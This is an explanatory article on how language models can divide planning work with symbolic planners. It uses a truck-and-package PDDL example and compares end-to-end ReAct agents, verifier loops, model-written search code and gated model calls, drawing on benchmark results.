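# Where language models belong in a planning loop: symbolic planners, gated model calls and end-to-end agents

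## The planning loop and the jobs a language model can do in it

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions that turns a starting situation into one that meets a goal. Its classical tool is the symbolic planner, a program that searches over explicitly written states and actions. Researchers have recently also given planning problems to large language models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, which learn from huge bodies of text and answer in text. Many AI agents now rely on such a model to decide what to do next.

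Outside textbook problems, a plan rarely works unchanged from start to finish, so systems that plan work in a cycle called the planning loop. In each cycle, the system updates its representation of the world, chooses an action, carries it out, observes the result and revises the plan. A language model can do all, some or almost none of this work, and researchers disagree about how much it should do.

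Reliability and cost both depend on the answer. Each decision a language model makes has some chance of being wrong, and a long task contains many decisions. Each call to the model also takes time and money. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), the symbolic planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models in the comparison, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. A survey, *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), adds that an agent built on a language model uses tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), time and tool calls to plan. Such an agent therefore also has to decide how much to think before acting.

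### A truck, a package and two cities

Suppose a truck and a package are both in Paris and the package has to get to London. The standard notation for such a problem is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 so that planners could compete on the same tasks. A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file lists the kinds of object, the relations between them and the available actions. The task file names the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. For the truck, the core of the task file is short:

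```
(:init (at truck1 paris) (at package1 paris)
       (connected paris london) (connected london paris))
(:goal (at package1 london))
```

The first part is a state, a list of the facts that hold at one moment. Any fact missing from the list counts as false. The goal is a condition on states, and this one does not restrict where the truck ends up.

An action has a precondition, which must hold before the action is possible, and an effect, which lists the facts that become true or false afterwards. Driving looks like this:

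```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?v - truck ?a ?b - city)
  :precondition (and (connected ?a ?b) (at ?v ?a))
  :effect (and (at ?v ?b) (not (at ?v ?a))))
```

The names with question marks are blanks that the planner fills with actual trucks and cities. *TPP Propositional*, a domain file by Gerevini and Saetti for the fifth International Planning Competition, defines driving in the same way. Loading requires the truck and the package to be in the same place, as in the logistics domain of the planning library PDDL4J. Loading deletes the fact that the package is at that place and adds the fact that it is in the truck. Unloading does the reverse.

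A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state that meets the goal. Here it has three steps: load the package in Paris, drive to London, and unload. Checking the plan only requires tracking which facts are true after each step. After the loading, `(in package1 truck1)` is true and `(at package1 paris)` is false. The drive changes only the truck's position, and the package moves with the truck because `(in package1 truck1)` is still true. If the plan leaves out the loading, it fails at the last step because the precondition for unloading is false.

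### The jobs in the loop

Suppose the loading crew misses the package, and the truck reaches London while the package is still on the platform in Paris.

To recover, the system has to do four jobs. It has to track the state, which here means replacing its belief that the package is in the truck with the package's real location. (If nobody can see the platform, the system can at best hold a belief state, a probability distribution over the places where the package might be.) It has to choose the next action. It has to check each action, beforehand by testing whether the preconditions hold and afterwards by comparing the result with the prediction. Finally, it has to repair the plan, here by sending the truck back. Choosing and checking both rely on a world model, which is whatever the system uses to predict what an action will do. In this example the world model is the PDDL domain file, but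 it could also be a simulator written in Python or the language model's own guess.

Current agents tend to combine these jobs. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as one loop of prompts in which the language model must decide what to believe, what to do, what went wrong and how to repair it. The harness, the program that selects the model's input and runs its actions, adds little planning. When such an agent fails, its designers find it hard to tell which job failed.

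### Four ways to divide the work

The table gives the four main views of who should do what.

| View | Tracks the state | Chooses actions | Checks | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides every step | Model | Model | Model, from what the world returns | Model |
| The model proposes and a program checks | Verifier, from written rules | Model | Verifier | Model, from the verifier's complaints |
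| The model writes a program and the program plans | Program | Search algorithm | Program, after tests of the code | Search algorithm, from the new state |
| A symbolic planner leads and calls the model through a gate | Program | Planner | Program | Program, or the model when the gate opens |

The first kind of system is an end-to-end agent. The model reads a description of the truck's situation and outputs an action. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input. When the package is missing in London, the model has to detect this from the latest message, infer where the package is and turn the truck round. There is no separate record of the state unless the model writes one. But nobody has to write a domain file, and the model can respond to messages that the PDDL above has no vocabulary to express, such as "the crew says the pallet was too heavy".

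In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a model's plans should have to pass a verifier, a program that tests plans against written rules, before they are carried out. Suppose the model proposes that a truck drive to London and unload a package. The verifier steps through the plan, finds that the package is not in the truck at the second step, and reports this to the model, which tries again.

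Under the third view, the model writes code for a whole class of problems and isn't given the individual delivery. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had language models write two pieces of code for each kind of problem: a successor function, which takes a state and returns every possible action with the state it leads to, and a goal test. An ordinary search algorithm then used this code to solve every instance of four search problems, after only a few calls to the model. A human expert had to give feedback to get the code right, but Cao, Katz and colleagues later replaced that feedback with automatic tests in *Automating Thought of Search*. In the delivery example, the same two functions would work for fifty trucks and a thousand packages. If the crew misses a package, the program searches again from the new state.

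Jung and Son take the fourth view, in which a symbolic planner runs the loop and a gate, a rule computed on every turn, determines whether the system calls the language model. A single missed package would not open the gate, since the planner can replan without the model. If predictions about the Paris crew kept failing, the gate might open, and the model could suggest a change of policy, such as inspecting the truck before it leaves. In their experiment on a noisy version of the board game Battleship, the system called the model on 4.3% of turns. They advise designers to "exhaust declarative structure first", which means writing down whatever rules the task allows and using the model for the rest.

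### What a search algorithm can guarantee

A planning method is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Search algorithms can have both properties, and the truck example is small enough to show why.

The truck can be in two places and the package in three (Paris, London or the truck), which makes six states. Breadth-first search explores states in order of their distance from the start, first those one action away, then those two actions away, and keeps a list of those it has seen. From the start, the truck can leave empty or load the package. If it leaves empty, it can only drive back to Paris. If it loads the package, it can drive to London and unload there, which reaches the goal. The search has met five of the six states and returns the three-step plan. The plan must be valid because the algorithm took only actions whose preconditions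 held and stopped only at a state that passed the goal test. If no plan existed, the search would have run out of states and reported that there was none. *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (2025) attributes completeness to the stored frontier, which lets the search back up and try another path. Hill-climbing and similar methods keep only the current state, can get stuck, and typically don't guarantee completeness.

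Cao and colleagues define soundness and completeness for successor functions and goal tests. Let f(s, a) be the state that action a leads to from state s. A successor function succ is sound if it lists only real transitions, succ(s) ⊆ {(a, f(s, a))}, and complete if it lists all of them, succ(s) ⊇ {(a, f(s, a))}. A goal test is sound if it rejects every non-goal state and complete if it accepts every goal state. Small coding errors can break either property. A successor function that lets the truck load a package from another city is unsound, and the search can return impossible plans. One that includes the road from Paris to London but not the road back is incomplete. The search still solves the original task, but if the truck starts in London and the package in Paris, it wrongly reports that no plan exists.

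Soundness seems more important to protect than completeness. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), Chen, Zenn and colleagues tested planning programs written by language models and found that soundness was important for performance, while completeness was not always necessary. Both guarantees also hold only relative to the written model. If the file lists a road that has closed, the planner may return a plan that uses it, which is valid in the model but impossible to drive.

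A language model guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, because it produces a plan as text, one token after another. It can include an action whose precondition is false, and it can answer that there is no plan without working through the alternatives. An external verifier restores soundness by rejecting invalid plans, but it cannot restore completeness because, as Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge, the system can only return a plan that the model proposes at some point.

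Kambhampati and colleagues also made a stronger claim, that a system that takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the question, cannot do principled reasoning on its own. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have weakened this argument. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning tokens when they replaced the meaningful names in a task with random strings, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. A model can evidently use more computation on a harder problem, but it still has no procedure that ensures this computation covers every case.

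A complete algorithm is guaranteed to find a plan if one exists, but that doesn't ensure a high score, because it can run out of time or memory first. A problem with only ten cities, ten packages and one truck has about 259 billion states. *PlanBench* (2022) and *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), both by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, found that language models could not plan reliably. In the 2023 tests, only about 12% of the plans from the best model, GPT-4, worked. Language models have since improved. In a study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new tasks, while the strongest symbolic planner solved 234 with half an hour per task.

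### How small errors add up

The usual argument against letting a language model decide every step is that the chance of failure grows with the length of the plan. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and no error can be undone, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 37%. Carrying 25 packages from Paris to London one at a time, with the truck returning empty between deliveries, takes about 100 actions.

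Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the task length n at which the chance of success falls to s. They get n ≈ ln(s) / ln(p).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
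| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 6,900 steps |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times longer. Pessimists can therefore cite the formula by reading along the rows, and optimists can cite it by reading down the columns.

Real agents break its assumptions in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running total as the words came in, so the models had the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Most models did the first turn almost perfectly. But without step-by-step reasoning, even the best model got through fifteen turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, later turns got worse, so one mistake made the next more likely. Models that reasoned before answering did not show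 this effect.

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a departure in the opposite direction. They tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked web-service tasks, and the success rate on the longest chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the single-task success rates. Part of the gap may arise because successful runs on the longest chains typically needed only 14 calls, so an agent did not have to get 20 separate things right. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, accordingly treats independent compounding as a useful null model, not an established law.

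The assumption that matters most for design is that errors cannot be undone. Loading the wrong package takes two extra actions to fix if someone notices in Paris, and far more if the customer in London has already opened it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run as clean, contaminated or failed. In its example, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. If errors are never repaired, about one run in ten has not failed after 100 steps. If each step has a 25% chance of repairing an error, about six in ten have not. The rates are invented, but they show how much detecting and repairing errors can help even if the error rate per step stays the same. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an extreme case, a system that corrects errors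 at each step and completed more than a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake.

Each division of labour changes a different part of this calculation. An end-to-end agent has to raise p, or get better at noticing and undoing its own mistakes. A verifier stops an impossible action before it takes effect, so a slip leads to another model call instead of a wasted trip. A model that writes the planning program makes only a handful of decisions, but a mistake in one recurs in every plan that depends on it, which is why Cao and colleagues put so much work into tests. With a gate that opens on 4.3% of turns, the model makes about four decisions in a 100-turn task, and if each has a 99% chance of being right, all four are right 96% of the time. The 96% assumes that the symbolic planner makes no mistakes, which requires its written model of the world to be accurate.

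## First view: the language model decides every step

Somebody has to write a symbolic planner's model of the world and keep it accurate. The model for the truck and the package takes a page of PDDL. A working depot also has locked gates, late drivers and pallets too heavy to lift, and the planner can't account for these until someone adds the facts and actions that describe them. People who favour end-to-end agents would rather avoid that work.

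### Why leave it all to the model

A language model's training data includes text about locked gates. The model can also accept a goal like "get this to my sister before the weekend", which PDDL can't express until someone specifies an address and a deadline. Corrêa and colleagues, who build symbolic planners, list similar strengths: language models handle natural language, incomplete specifications and new domains without engineering effort.

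Supporters of this view also expect language models to keep improving, and an end-to-end agent improves whenever its owner swaps in a better model. A symbolic planner needs a new domain file for each kind of task, because one written for deliveries is no use in a hospital, and the file stays the same until someone revises it.

The general argument for this view comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, but computing power looks fixed over the length of a research project, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to do better. The added knowledge helps at first, but later it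 stops helping and even gets in the way, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search or learning instead. In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, and Sutton describes similar cases in speech recognition and computer vision.

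Sutton's essay does not clearly count against symbolic planners. Sutton names search, alongside learning, as one of the two methods that scale, and a symbolic planner is a search program. The program that beat Kasparov also had the rules of chess written into it by hand. Similarly, a PDDL domain can contain the rules of delivering packages without any advice on how to deliver them well. But Sutton also argues that researchers should not build in simple ways of thinking about space or objects, because the complexity of the outside world is endless. A list of trucks, cities and packages is a simple way of thinking about objects. The essay therefore supports the first view best where the rules of the task are open-ended, and much less where they are short enough to fit on a page.

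The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He granted that Sutton had many good examples, but linked the argument to a fashion among newer researchers for preferring large learning networks and massive computing power to structure designed for a purpose.

### The ReAct loop

Many end-to-end agents follow a pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. One turn of it goes like this:

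1. The harness gives the model the task, the available actions and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes a short passage of reasoning, for example that the truck has arrived in London and the package should now come off.
3. The model names one action, here unloading the package.
4. The harness attempts the action and receives an observation, here that the truck is empty.
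5. The harness adds the reasoning, the action and the observation to the record, and the next turn begins.

The written reasoning affects the world only through the actions that follow it. The model reads the reasoning before producing its next words, so a conclusion on one line, such as that the crew missed the package, can influence the action on the next.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) describes such an agent as a function from its history to its next call. The history is h = ⟨o₀, x₁, o₁, …, xₜ, oₜ⟩, where o₀ is the instruction, each x is a call the agent made and each later o is the result of that call. Nothing else carries over from turn to turn. If the agent believes that a package is in Paris, it is because the model can work that out from h.

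In this design, the model has to process the whole history on every turn. If each turn adds k tokens, the model reads about k·n²/2 tokens over n turns. At 500 tokens a turn, a 100-turn delivery requires about 2.5 million. Providers usually charge less for repeated input, which lowers the cost, but it still grows with the square of the number of turns.

### Whole plans against competition planners

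This approach depends on the model choosing good actions, and for years models didn't. In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with the symbolic planner Fast Downward. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, still solved only 63.4% of the problems each, and the models did worst when a plan had to coordinate scarce resources.

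Corrêa and colleagues then ran the comparison that holders of the first view can now cite. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The block-stacking problems in PlanBench, the older test, have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps, whereas the new ones have up to 477 blocks and some plans run past 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. A validation program called VAL checked every plan.

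Among the symbolic planners, LAMA is the usual baseline in such studies, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. Corrêa and Seipp helped build Scorpion Maidu, so they had no obvious reason to favour the language models. The table gives the number of tasks solved. For the two language models, the second figure is the number solved with the names scrambled into random strings.

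| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stack blocks) | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic (run an elevator) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
| Rovers (explore a planet) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
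| Sokoban (push boxes into place) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner (collect tools, tighten nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| All 360 tasks | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 / 152 | 245 / 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks. A few releases later, GPT-4.1 solved 20, which put it level with LAMA.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which is close to a draw. The model had a single attempt at each task, and in Transport it did better with the scrambled names than with the real ones, so a difference of a few tasks may be luck. The lead also depends on having to use the same planner for every domain. Someone who picked the best of the three for each domain would solve 253 tasks.

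Results vary widely between domains. The models do best where one pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. The planners stay far ahead in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban, where the best planners for each domain together solve 101 of the 135 tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 67. Finding a plan in Miconic is easy, because the elevator can fetch its passengers one by one. The models probably struggle there because they make mistakes when writing out hundreds of steps for as many as 470 passengers. LAMA's longest Miconic plan has 1,438 steps. If steps succeeded independently, a model would need about 99.95% accuracy per step for an even chance of getting that many right. GPT-5 did produce one valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps. Sokoban is hard because the player can push a box but not pull it, so one bad push may make the task unsolvable.

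These results can give only limited support to the first view. Every model had the hand-written PDDL domain in its prompt, and nothing unexpected happened during execution. The experiment tests whether a language model can choose actions when someone has already written down the rules, but end-to-end agents are meant to avoid the need to write those rules by hand.

### Had the models seen the puzzles before?

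Although the tasks were new, their domains may have been familiar. Blocksworld and Sokoban appear throughout the planning literature, and a model may have learned how to solve them in general. Scrambling the names tested for this, since it makes no difference to a symbolic planner. With scrambled names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 fell from 20 to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer.

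A model can recognise a scrambled domain from its structure. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the random strings, but never named the other four domains. If recognition explained the scores, scrambling should have lowered them more in the unrecognised domains. Instead, the model solved seven fewer tasks in each group of four. This is good evidence that recognition doesn't explain the scores, but it isn't conclusive, because a model could use a familiar pattern without naming it in its reasoning.

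Holders of the first view can also question how much the scrambled test matters in practice, because people at real depots use ordinary words such as "truck", and language models are meant partly to use what those words suggest.

A related doubt is whether such a model represents the state of the world or only produces likely-looking actions. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) trained a small model, Gemma 2 9B, on valid plans in two planning domains. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to the model's internal activations, could then separate valid from invalid next actions and detect whether some, but not all, facts about the state were true. Training on random walks through the domain gave a more accurate internal representation than training on good plans, probably because good plans visit fewer states.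 So a language model can learn a partial world model from examples, but people cannot inspect it for gaps as they would a PDDL file.

### Do newer models keep improving?

So far, newer models have quickly become better at choosing every step. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu et al., 2026) tested models on five visual puzzles that they had to solve step by step, such as rotating pipe segments until water could flow through all of them, or moving plugs until no two ropes crossed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 8.0% of the episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol 19.8% and GPT-6 Astra 49.8%. On the pipe puzzle alone, the three scored 0%, 11% and 55%. Every model in the study was better at answering questions about such scenes than at acting in them, and even on the easy puzzles the best model did worse than people.

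Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, looked at whole plans from recent models. A sliding puzzle has numbered tiles on a four-by-four board with one empty cell, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. Models had to write out the complete list of moves in one response, without tools or feedback. The researchers split the score into three factors, SPE = R × Q × E. R is the share of plans in which every move is legal. Q is the share of those legal plans that reach the goal, and E is the average, over the finished plans, of the shortest possible length divided by the actual length. These are the results on 320 boards whose shortest solutions take 10 to 40 moves, with three attempts per board:

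| Model | R | Q | E | SPE | Plans of the shortest length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 0.830 | 0.830 | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.807 | 0.807 | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.745 | 0.745 | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 85.0% | 0.558 | 0.466 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% | 0.615 | 0.344 | 0.8% |

The three strongest models solved every board, including 80 harder ones whose shortest solutions take 50 or 60 moves. But on those harder boards they averaged between 71 and 99 moves more than necessary, which more than doubles the length of the plan. The boards were also relatively easy, because a shortest solution never has to move a tile away from its target position. An ordinary search program guided by the tiles' distances will always find a shortest solution. Corrêa and colleagues similarly say that symbolic planners still have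 a decisive advantage in optimal planning, where only a shortest plan counts. The researchers know of no method that generates plans purely with a language model and guarantees an optimal one.

Performance drops again when the model has physical goals. *WorldLeague (2026)*, a benchmark from November, covers tasks such as navigating and rearranging objects. Claude Fable 5.2 achieved 13 of 60 goals and got no credit on 35. On the 59 tasks that every system attempted, it achieved 12, GPT-6.1 Sol eight and GPT-6 Astra seven. Failures may come as much from misjudging what the camera shows as from bad planning, so the benchmark measures whole agents better than their planning. Whole-agent performance is still the relevant measure for anyone who wants the model to do every job.

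There is also an argument that progress is lopsided. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models of up to 27 billion parameters eight kinds of planning question, 130 of each. They fitted statistical models borrowed from educational testing, and the best fit had two separate abilities, with the chance that model i answers question j correctly equal to

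pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) · σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂).

Here θ is the model's level on each ability, b is how much of that ability the question demands, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. The first ability covers single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second covers whether a goal can be reached at all and which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second.

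If this held for frontier models, they would get better at each delivery step but remain poor at recognising impossible deliveries. It may not hold, because Huang and colleagues tested small models, and the gains on long competition tasks would be hard to explain if only single steps had improved. But few of the tests above check whether a model can recognise a task that has no solution, so high scores on them are weak evidence of that ability.

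### Acting one step at a time

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks in plain English, ten of them impossible. They checked every action against a PDDL model of the task that the language models could not see. The language model either returned a complete plan or worked as an agent that could look at the state or act on it. In the agent version, an action with an unmet precondition ended the episode.

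All four models did worse as agents than when they planned in advance, even though an agent can match any planner built on the same model by fetching the full description, making a complete plan and carrying it out. The best planning configuration solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks, while the best agent, GPT-4o with ReAct, solved 40%. Only 7.3% of the agents' actions came after a fresh look at the state. Forbidden actions ended about two-thirds of the solvable episodes, and adding a second model call to criticise each action before it happened did not help.

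Across both versions, the models recognised only 32 of 360 impossible tasks. They declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts.

Two things limit what this shows about current agents. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their cheaper versions, none of which reasons at length before answering. Ending the episode at the first forbidden action also removes the main advantage of ReAct, which is that the agent reads the error and tries something else. That rule is fairer for tasks where a mistake may do harm before anyone can correct it, such as moving a patient into the wrong ward, than for tasks where a mistake only wastes a minute, such as trying to unload an empty truck.

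With a newer model and room to recover, the step-by-step agent comes out ahead. Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, put three kinds of planner in a simulated home, all using GPT-5.6 Luna. They varied what the robot remembered about the home and what it found there, such as a jug that had moved from the table into the closed fridge. Over 1,350 episodes, these were the averages:

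| Planner | Whole task done | Share of requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 45% | 72% |
| VLM-TAMP: the model sets subgoals and a PDDL planner finds the actions | 32% | 51% |
| Tru-POMDP: a search over a belief state, with guesses from the model | 33% | 56% |

This is the most direct evidence for the first view, because the same language model did better without the symbolic machinery. But some of the gap comes from a flaw in VLM-TAMP that a better design could fix. It sometimes carried out its planned actions and stopped with requirements unmet, because finishing a subgoal didn't trigger a check of the whole task. ReAct also had some help from the harness, which gave it a structured description of the home along with the history.

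ReAct also handled surprises poorly. On a score that combines how many requirements it met and how efficiently it acted, it got 0.71 when its initial memory was accurate and 0.52 when that memory was out of date. It lost 18.8 percentage points when the target object was hidden, more than either rival. When the object wasn't in the home, it sometimes kept going back to places it had already searched, again failing to recognize an impossible goal.

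### Plans that agents announce and then drop

An agent could avoid some of these failures by making a plan at the start and keeping to it. Many agents write a plan first, and *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) checks whether they follow it.

The experiments tested three open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B) on household tasks in the text simulator ALFWorld, on two sets of web tasks and on software repairs. In one condition, the model chose a type of plan, wrote the plan out and then worked through an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its input. A program compared the plan with the actions afterwards. The agent passed if every step the program could match appeared in the declared order, even with other actions in between.

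On household tasks, software repairs and one of the web sets, between 12% and 45% of the runs passed, depending on the model. On the other web set, WebArena, 42% to 68% did. Agents followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. These figures are rough, because on a sample of 100 runs the program agreed only weakly with human raters (a kappa of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two raters agreed with each other about as weakly (0.35), which suggests that it is hard to say what counts as following a plan.

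An agent that departs from its plan isn't necessarily a bad one. Agents observe the result of each action because the plan may need to change. If the plan is to drive to London but the truck is empty, the agent should change the plan. Oota and colleagues could test whether such departures helped. They built four programs, one for each type of plan, that controlled the order of work while the language model still did the work. One program, for example, split the task into subgoals and handed each to a separate worker.

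In ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 44% of tasks with plain ReAct, 48% with a written plan that nothing enforced, and 84% with the subgoal program. On software repairs the figures were 38%, 36% and 44%. On one of the web sets, plain ReAct did as well as the best program. The highest score in ALFWorld, 92%, came from a program that tried several plans in full and kept the best run. That works in a simulator that can start over, but not for real tasks that can't be repeated, such as delivering a package.

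So on these tasks, at least in the household simulator, the departures hurt the agents more than they helped. Adding a plan to the prompt helped little, and a judging model's rating of a plan had almost no relation to whether the task succeeded. These are mid-sized open models, so such programs may help the strongest models less. Only ablations on those models can settle this.

### Validity, energy and time

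The oldest objection to this view is that nothing guarantees a valid plan. A plan written in advance can be checked with a validator, as Corrêa and colleagues did, and the best models may need this check less and less. Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 made no illegal move in 1,200 sliding-puzzle plans each. Even if the attempts were independent, that result doesn't rule out an error in about one plan in 400, which would give a depot that makes thousands of plans a week several illegal ones. A validator also needs the rules of the task in writing, so anyone who adds one has to write the domain file that this view otherwise avoids.

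Letting a language model decide every step is also expensive. Language models need far more hardware than symbolic planners, and Corrêa and colleagues put the gap in energy and time at orders of magnitude. Acting step by step adds to this. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, a ReAct episode used about 17 times as many tokens as asking for a plan outright. Defenders of this view can reply that writing a domain file for a symbolic planner costs money too. A few dollars of model time is cheaper than a morning of an engineer's work for a single delivery, but the engineer's work soon pays for itself at a depot that plans the same kind of route every day. With such repeated use in mind, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning in the LLM Era* for using language models to build planners that hardly need a model once they are running.

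## Second view: the model proposes and a symbolic checker decides

In the second view, the language model proposes plans, and a program with the actions' preconditions written into it can reject them. Such a program could have stopped the forbidden actions that ended most of the solvable episodes in the agent tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues called their version of this idea LLM-Modulo, after SAT modulo theories, a technique that pairs a general logic solver with specialised ones. They argued that language models have much approximate knowledge about how people get things done, which makes them useful for guessing plans but not for judging them.

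The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan, which a bank of critics then evaluates. Hard critics check correctness, including preconditions, timing and resource limits. For a PDDL problem, the hard critic can be VAL, the validation program that Corrêa and colleagues used to grade plans. Soft critics judge style or the user's preferences. These can be language models, since a mistake about style doesn't make a plan impossible. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the round limit is reached.

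People help write the rules once per domain and clarify the request once per problem, but they take no part in the loop itself. Prompting the model by hand would take too long, and someone who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer without noticing.

Suppose the truck now starts in London, while the package is still in Paris and still has to reach London. The loop might run like this:

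| Round | The model's plan | The verifier's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load in Paris, drive to London, unload | Step 1 is impossible: loading in Paris requires `(at truck1 paris)`, and the truck is in London |
| 2 | Drive to Paris, load, drive to London | Every step is possible, but `(at package1 london)` is false at the end, because the package is still in the truck |
| 3 | Drive to Paris, load, drive to London, unload | Valid |

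The first plan would have worked when the truck started in Paris, so it is a natural mistake for a model that has seen many deliveries. Every action in the second plan is legal, but the plan does not reach the goal, so the verifier has to check the goal as well as the preconditions.

A checker can also accept an invalid plan. In *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that has to put a candle in a closed gift basket. If the plan skips opening the basket, a program that only updates its list of facts can still record the candle as inside. They therefore count a plan as a strict pass only if it reaches the goal without violating any precondition.

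### What the loop added

Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, up from about a third in a single attempt. It reached 70% in a logistics domain. In Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same problem with misleading names, it reached only about 10% because it rarely proposed a plan that VAL could approve. On a travel-planning test, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved six times as many problems as the best earlier prompting method, which solved only 0.7%.

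Two later experiments used the same loop on more tasks and models. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) allowed ten rounds on four scheduling tasks. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) allowed five on Blocksworld problems. The first four rows come from Gundawar and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

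| Task | Model | Single attempt | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Trips through several cities | GPT-4o | 3.4% | 40.0% |
| Meeting friends across a city | GPT-4o | 49.1% | 59.8% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 56.1% | 83.3% |
| Blocksworld | GPT-4o | 35.5% | 69.5% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% | 100% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | GPT-4o | 0% | 3.8% |
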